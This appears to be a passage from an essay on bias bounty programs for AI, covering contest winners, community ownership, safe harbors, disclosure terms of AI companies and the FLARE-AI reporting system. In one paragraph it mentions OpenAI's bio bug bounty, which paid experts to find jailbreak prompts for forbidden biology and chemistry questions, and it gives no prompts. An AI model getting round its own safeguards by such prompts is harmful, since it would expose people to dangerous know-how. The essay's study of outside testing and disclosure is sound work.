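Every organizer except Bugcrowd let the public take part, yet most winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. A security professional took first prize even in the Department of Defense contest, which required no coding, with findings that included discrimination against pregnant women. Kucenko and colleagues looked up the backgrounds of Humane Intelligence's winners on LinkedIn but don't give those of the people who lost, so it isn't clear whether people without technical training did badly or never entered.

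The tasks probably explain much of the result. Bias Buccaneers and Humane Intelligence's contest on extremist images both asked people to build a model. Humane Intelligence's tree-planting contest, which offered $3,000 in prizes in total, also accepted essays, and its winners across all levels included people from ecology and economics. A research proposal by Globus-Harris and colleagues is the most technical. To earn a bounty, a hunter must identify a group that a model serves badly and supply a better model for that group.

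The Department of Defense could have spread its prize money among more people. It paid $250 to participants who passed a qualifying stage, which rewarded some work that didn't win, but the full $24,000 would have paid 20 people $50 an hour for 24 hours each.

Humane Intelligence has since announced in *Programs and services* that its bounties will move to Zindi, a platform for data science contests. It hopes to cut costs and include people without advanced degrees. It also plans standardized scoring, which will make entries easier to compare but could again favor people who can express a harm as a number.

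### Who should own the program

In *Bound by the Bounty*, Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023) asked queer people what they would want from a bias bounty. Some of the organizers had entered Twitter's contest and thought its scoring rules missed common harms to queer people. In 2022 they held an online workshop and an in-person workshop, each three hours long, at FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems. Nine teams of roughly three to five people either revised an existing way of grading harm or started from the harms of a particular AI system.

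Six teams discussed the risks of taking part in AI systems or bounties. Someone who reports a harm may reveal that they are queer, and looking for bias means reading more abuse. One team wanted anonymous reports and extra safeguards for young people. Three teams thought bounties were too technical for many communities. Participants also objected that a bounty can improve a system but offers no way to reject it. Some proposed a coalition of researchers and affected communities with the power to veto an AI system.

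Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot be effective unless communities own them, and that even then they must be combined with redress and the right to refuse a system. The workshop does not provide enough evidence for a claim this strong, because only two of the nine teams discussed ownership and incentives in detail, and all the participants were attending an academic conference on technology. The discussion still shows that people who know these harms well want a say in the rules, including how judges grade severity.

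Kucenko, Dennler and colleagues warn that companies might see designing a bounty with communities as an extra burden and decide not to hold one. They still recommend trying it and publishing case studies. If a community fully owned the bounty, it would have to pay for triage and would still depend on the company for data and repairs. One workshop team suggested that tech companies supply the tools and trusted local organizations, such as youth centers, look after the data. The company could also pay for triage while the community wrote the scoring rules and chose the judges.

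## Legal protection, publication and the risk of shielding companies

Even if a community writes the scoring rules, a company can still sue the people who test its system, close their accounts or keep their findings secret. Kenway and colleagues address these powers in their fifth finding. They recommend protecting adversarial research by outsiders and guaranteeing "some form of public disclosure". That wording could cover either a full report or a yearly count of complaints, but only a full report lets other people check the finding.

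### How a program can shield a company

Suppose the vendor of the tenant's lock pays a bounty platform to run a program. The vendor's rules cover the phone app and the door controller, but they cover face recognition only in good light. When a tester reports that the lock fails more often for people with darker skin, the vendor replies that the error rate meets its specification. It accepts and pays for a second report but doesn't let the finder publish it. At the end of the year, the vendor announces that outsiders examined the lock and that it fixed every problem they confirmed. The announcement is true, but the tenants still don't know that the lock fails more often for people with darker skin.

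Kenway and colleagues report that the platforms tend to favor their clients, that clients have the right not to disclose, and that Twitter chose a safe algorithm. The idea that a company would combine these powers and then cite the program as proof of its openness is an inference. Each step would suit the company and break no rule, but nobody has counted how often this happens.

According to an article excerpted on the link log dotat.at, Jonathan Leitschuh found a security flaw in the video-calling software Zoom that affected millions of Mac users. The company offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd on condition that he sign a non-disclosure agreement. He refused, though someone who needed the money might have signed. He gave Zoom 90 days to repair the flaw and published when it had not done so. Zoom fixed it after the bad press.

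Ellis and Stevens warn of a different risk, that badly designed bounties support a business model in which companies release unfinished products and rely on workers in insecure jobs to find the bugs. The lock's vendor could similarly skip testing on a balanced range of faces and wait for people who were locked out to report the problem.

### The critics of Twitter's contest

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, objected that Twitter had opened up only a minor algorithm and offered weak incentives. Another critic, Lopez, thought the contest had given outsiders limited access and stabilized the company's position. Entrants could run the model that cropped pictures, but the contest didn't cover the systems that choose which posts people see.

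Bogdan Kulynych, the first-prize winner, warned about harms that come from design, which are a harder problem because the company sees no bug to fix. OpenAI (2026) now runs a public bounty for safety problems that has a similar limit. Outside a few listed categories, it considers a flaw only if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The Brooklyn tenants who didn't want a landlord to track them had a simple remedy in mind, which was not to install the system, but a vendor with OpenAI's rule could answer that its product had nothing to repair.

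François replied to such doubts that holding the contest did Twitter no harm. This is a good argument to put to a nervous legal department but a weak answer to Lopez, because a contest that does the company no harm may also change nothing. The contest still had value, since entrants found faults that Twitter's own analysis had missed. But a company shouldn't be able to offer one contest of its choosing as evidence about all its other systems.

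Critics sometimes underrate the case for bounty platforms. HackerOne argues that standard legal terms spare researchers from interpreting different rules at every company. This would help a tenant organizer without a lawyer more than an experienced hacker. The platforms have a conflict of interest because companies pay them. A foundation or public agency could pay them instead, or an independent panel could settle disputes over publication.

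### When secrecy is reasonable

There are good reasons to delay publishing a security flaw. If the hacker at the online shop published her finding before the flaw was fixed, anyone could copy customers' addresses. OpenAI (2025) asks finders to keep details confidential while it works on a fix, and then agrees on a publication date with them. Some findings may be too dangerous to publish at all. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) paid invited experts to find prompts that made the model answer forbidden biology and chemistry questions, and put all their findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

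Bias reports need a different balance. Publishing details of how the lock sometimes opens for strangers could help a burglar, but publishing that it rejects its own tenants helps nobody break in and lets tenants know to ask for a backup key. The program could warn tenants immediately, leave out names and anything useful to intruders, and publish the rest after 90 days. Retraining the software might take longer, but tenants need the warning most while the lock is still faulty.

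A deadline also keeps companies from stalling. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports researchers' right to publish security flaws and asks only to coordinate the timing. But its bounty rules of May 2026 also require finders to wait for its written confirmation before they inform anyone else, and set no deadline for Anthropic to give it.

### Legal and technical safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or from losing their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built on the AJL report and asked AI companies for both kinds of protection.

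Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue people who follow its disclosure rules, for example by protecting users' privacy and allowing time for repairs. Anyone can qualify, but they may have to justify their conduct afterward, so the promise doesn't protect a person who uses research as a pretext for misuse. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company is not the sole judge of whether someone acted in good faith. The promise covers only civil lawsuits, since a company can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

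A technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. A researcher comparing the job references a chatbot writes for different groups, for example, has to send hundreds of nearly identical requests. If the company's software wrongly flags them as abuse and closes her account, a promise not to sue won't help her finish the comparison.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to provide this protection. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, as the University of Michigan acts as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access but give suspended researchers a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review. Advance approval would prevent more interruptions, but a tenant organizer with no university connections might find it hard to get and have to rely on an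 appeal after losing access.

They also reviewed the policies of seven AI developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None had a full safe harbor. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three, and only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions. Four of the seven had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized other people's work.

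Longpre and colleagues report that fear of suspension pushes researchers toward less sensitive problems. Their evidence comes from informal discussions with colleagues who had chosen to do sensitive research despite the risk of suspension. It can't show how many people avoided this research, and it probably leaves out those with the most to fear.

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, although its limits remained unclear. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

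### What protects a researcher now

People who test AI systems for bias in the United States have several possible legal protections, but most were written for security research.

| Protection | Whom it binds | Does it cover research on bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy of 2022 | Federal prosecutors | Uncertain, because it concerns security research |
| Exemptions from copyright law | Anyone enforcing the ban on bypassing access controls | No specific exemption, though security research has one |
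| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Companies that adopt it | Probably, if the bias is a flaw or an "unintended outcome" |
| Anthropic's disclosure and bounty terms | Anthropic | No, they protect research on technical security flaws |
| OpenAI's safe harbor, as extended in 2024 | OpenAI | Perhaps, if it counts as academic research on model safety |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or beyond what it authorized. Many violations are also crimes. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, pointed out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy's definition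 of good faith refers to "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a face-recognition lock can be biased without having either.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works, which can include software. The Librarian of Congress may grant exemptions every three years (Federal Register, 2024). Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers bypass these controls to study bias in generative AI and share their methods. The Copyright Office recognized the importance of the research but recommended against the exemption, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

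Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the request failed because Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201. If she was right, an exemption would have done little for a researcher whose account the company had closed, and a technical safe harbor would help more. The office's current rulemaking, the *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, covers ten classes of proposed exemptions, with first comments due on December 7, 2026. The existing exemptions run until October 2027.

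Companies now promise researchers more protection than the law does. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbor for AI research that its clients can adopt. Under the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a client agrees not to sue good-faith researchers, even for bypassing technical controls, and exempts them from terms of service that would interfere with their research. If someone else sues, the client will make it known that the research was done in good faith. HackerOne also advises that the company alone should not decide what counts as good faith, as Longpre and colleagues had asked.

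The wording still leaves gaps for algorithmic harm. It covers a search for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so a company could argue that it excludes tracking tenants, because the lock is meant to do that. The researcher must also mainly aim to improve the security or safety of the system or its users. That includes the tenant, who uses her lock, but arguably not a prisoner whom a court's software rates as risky, because the prisoner does not use the software. A sympathetic company would probably protect research on both systems, but a hostile one could object.

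Adoption is optional as well. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but clients must opt in to the AI version. Even if a client does, a bias report may be legally safe to send but earn nothing, because adopting the safe harbor doesn't change which systems a program covers. The safe harbor also binds only the company that adopts it, so if the lock's vendor does, the landlord can still object to tests at the door.

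Anthropic's terms are narrower. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with the content of their answers, and its bounty rules of May 2026 also exclude model content. Anthropic invites people to email such reports, but its promise not to sue covers research under the policy. The company also keeps "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, the same wording that Longpre and colleagues criticized in 2024.

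### One report to many recipients

Even when researchers can report a flaw safely, they still have to decide where to send the report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, called for stronger ways for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. HackerOne lists the paper among the proposals behind its AI safe harbor. The paper also influenced a shared reporting system that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues designed after comparing 12 existing systems, and described in *FLARE-AI* (2026).

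A person reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI directs the person to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise the answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has 30. The person can then just download the report or send it in one step to AI developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

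Sending one report to many recipients weakens a company's control over what becomes known, because the company may no longer be the only one with the report. But recipients don't have to publish it, repair anything or reply. Of the 12 systems in the survey, nine allowed public disclosure but only three accepted anonymous reports, and there was little evidence that AI developers published reports or shared them with competitors. Sharing a report this way can also break a company's rules. If someone reported a security flaw in Claude to an incident database before getting Anthropic's written confirmation, she would break the company's bounty rules and could lose its legal protection.

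The tenant could probably fill in the short form, but people like her didn't help design it. The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, mainly developers, academics and groups that handle reports of flaws. It tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report flaws they had already found. The researchers asked for an "unknown" option in some fields, and the team made changes in response. That should help a tenant who can't name the software in her lock. But the system uses the name of the affected model to choose recipients automatically, and those recipients couldn't get her a key or compensation. For now, an advocate is more likely to use it on her behalf. The team hasn't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster triage.

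### What a program should publish about its results

Publishing individual findings would not show how a company treated the other reports. To judge the program, the public also needs to know how many reports the company received, how many it accepted, how many led to a fix and how many led to a remedy for the person affected. Suppose 400 people report the lock to its vendor in a year. The vendor accepts 100 of the reports, fixes the problem in 80 cases and provides a remedy to 12 people. It can truthfully announce that it fixed 80 percent of confirmed problems, even though it fixed the problem for only 20 percent of the people who reported one and provided a remedy to only 3 percent.

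They also need clear definitions:

- **Received:** the number of people who reported and the number of separate problems, because 80 reports may describe one fault.
- **Accepted:** the number accepted, with the reasons for rejecting the rest. A large share rejected as out of scope would suggest that the vendor had drawn its rules too narrowly.
- **Fixed:** repairs to the lock, listed separately from workarounds such as a backup key.
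- **Remedied:** the number of people who regained access or received compensation, whether or not their reports were duplicates.
- **Time taken:** the typical time from receipt to each result, and the number and age of cases still open. If the vendor fixed 50 problems in 30 days each and left 50 others open for a year, an average based only on the finished cases would be 30 days.

The program should also report how many finders asked to publish their findings and how often the company refused or delayed permission. Otherwise a company could report good repair figures and still keep the most embarrassing findings secret.

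Companies publish much less than this about AI. OpenAI, for example, keeps a public list of confirmed security flaws, but the policy behind it excludes problems with a model's behavior, and the list doesn't show how many reports the company rejected. Bounty platforms publish reports about the hackers who work through them, but Akgul and colleagues found that these seemed to be marketing and that nobody had independently verified them. A program for algorithmic harm should let an auditor chosen by neither the company nor the platform check a sample of its cases, including rejected ones, and ask the people who reported them what happened next.
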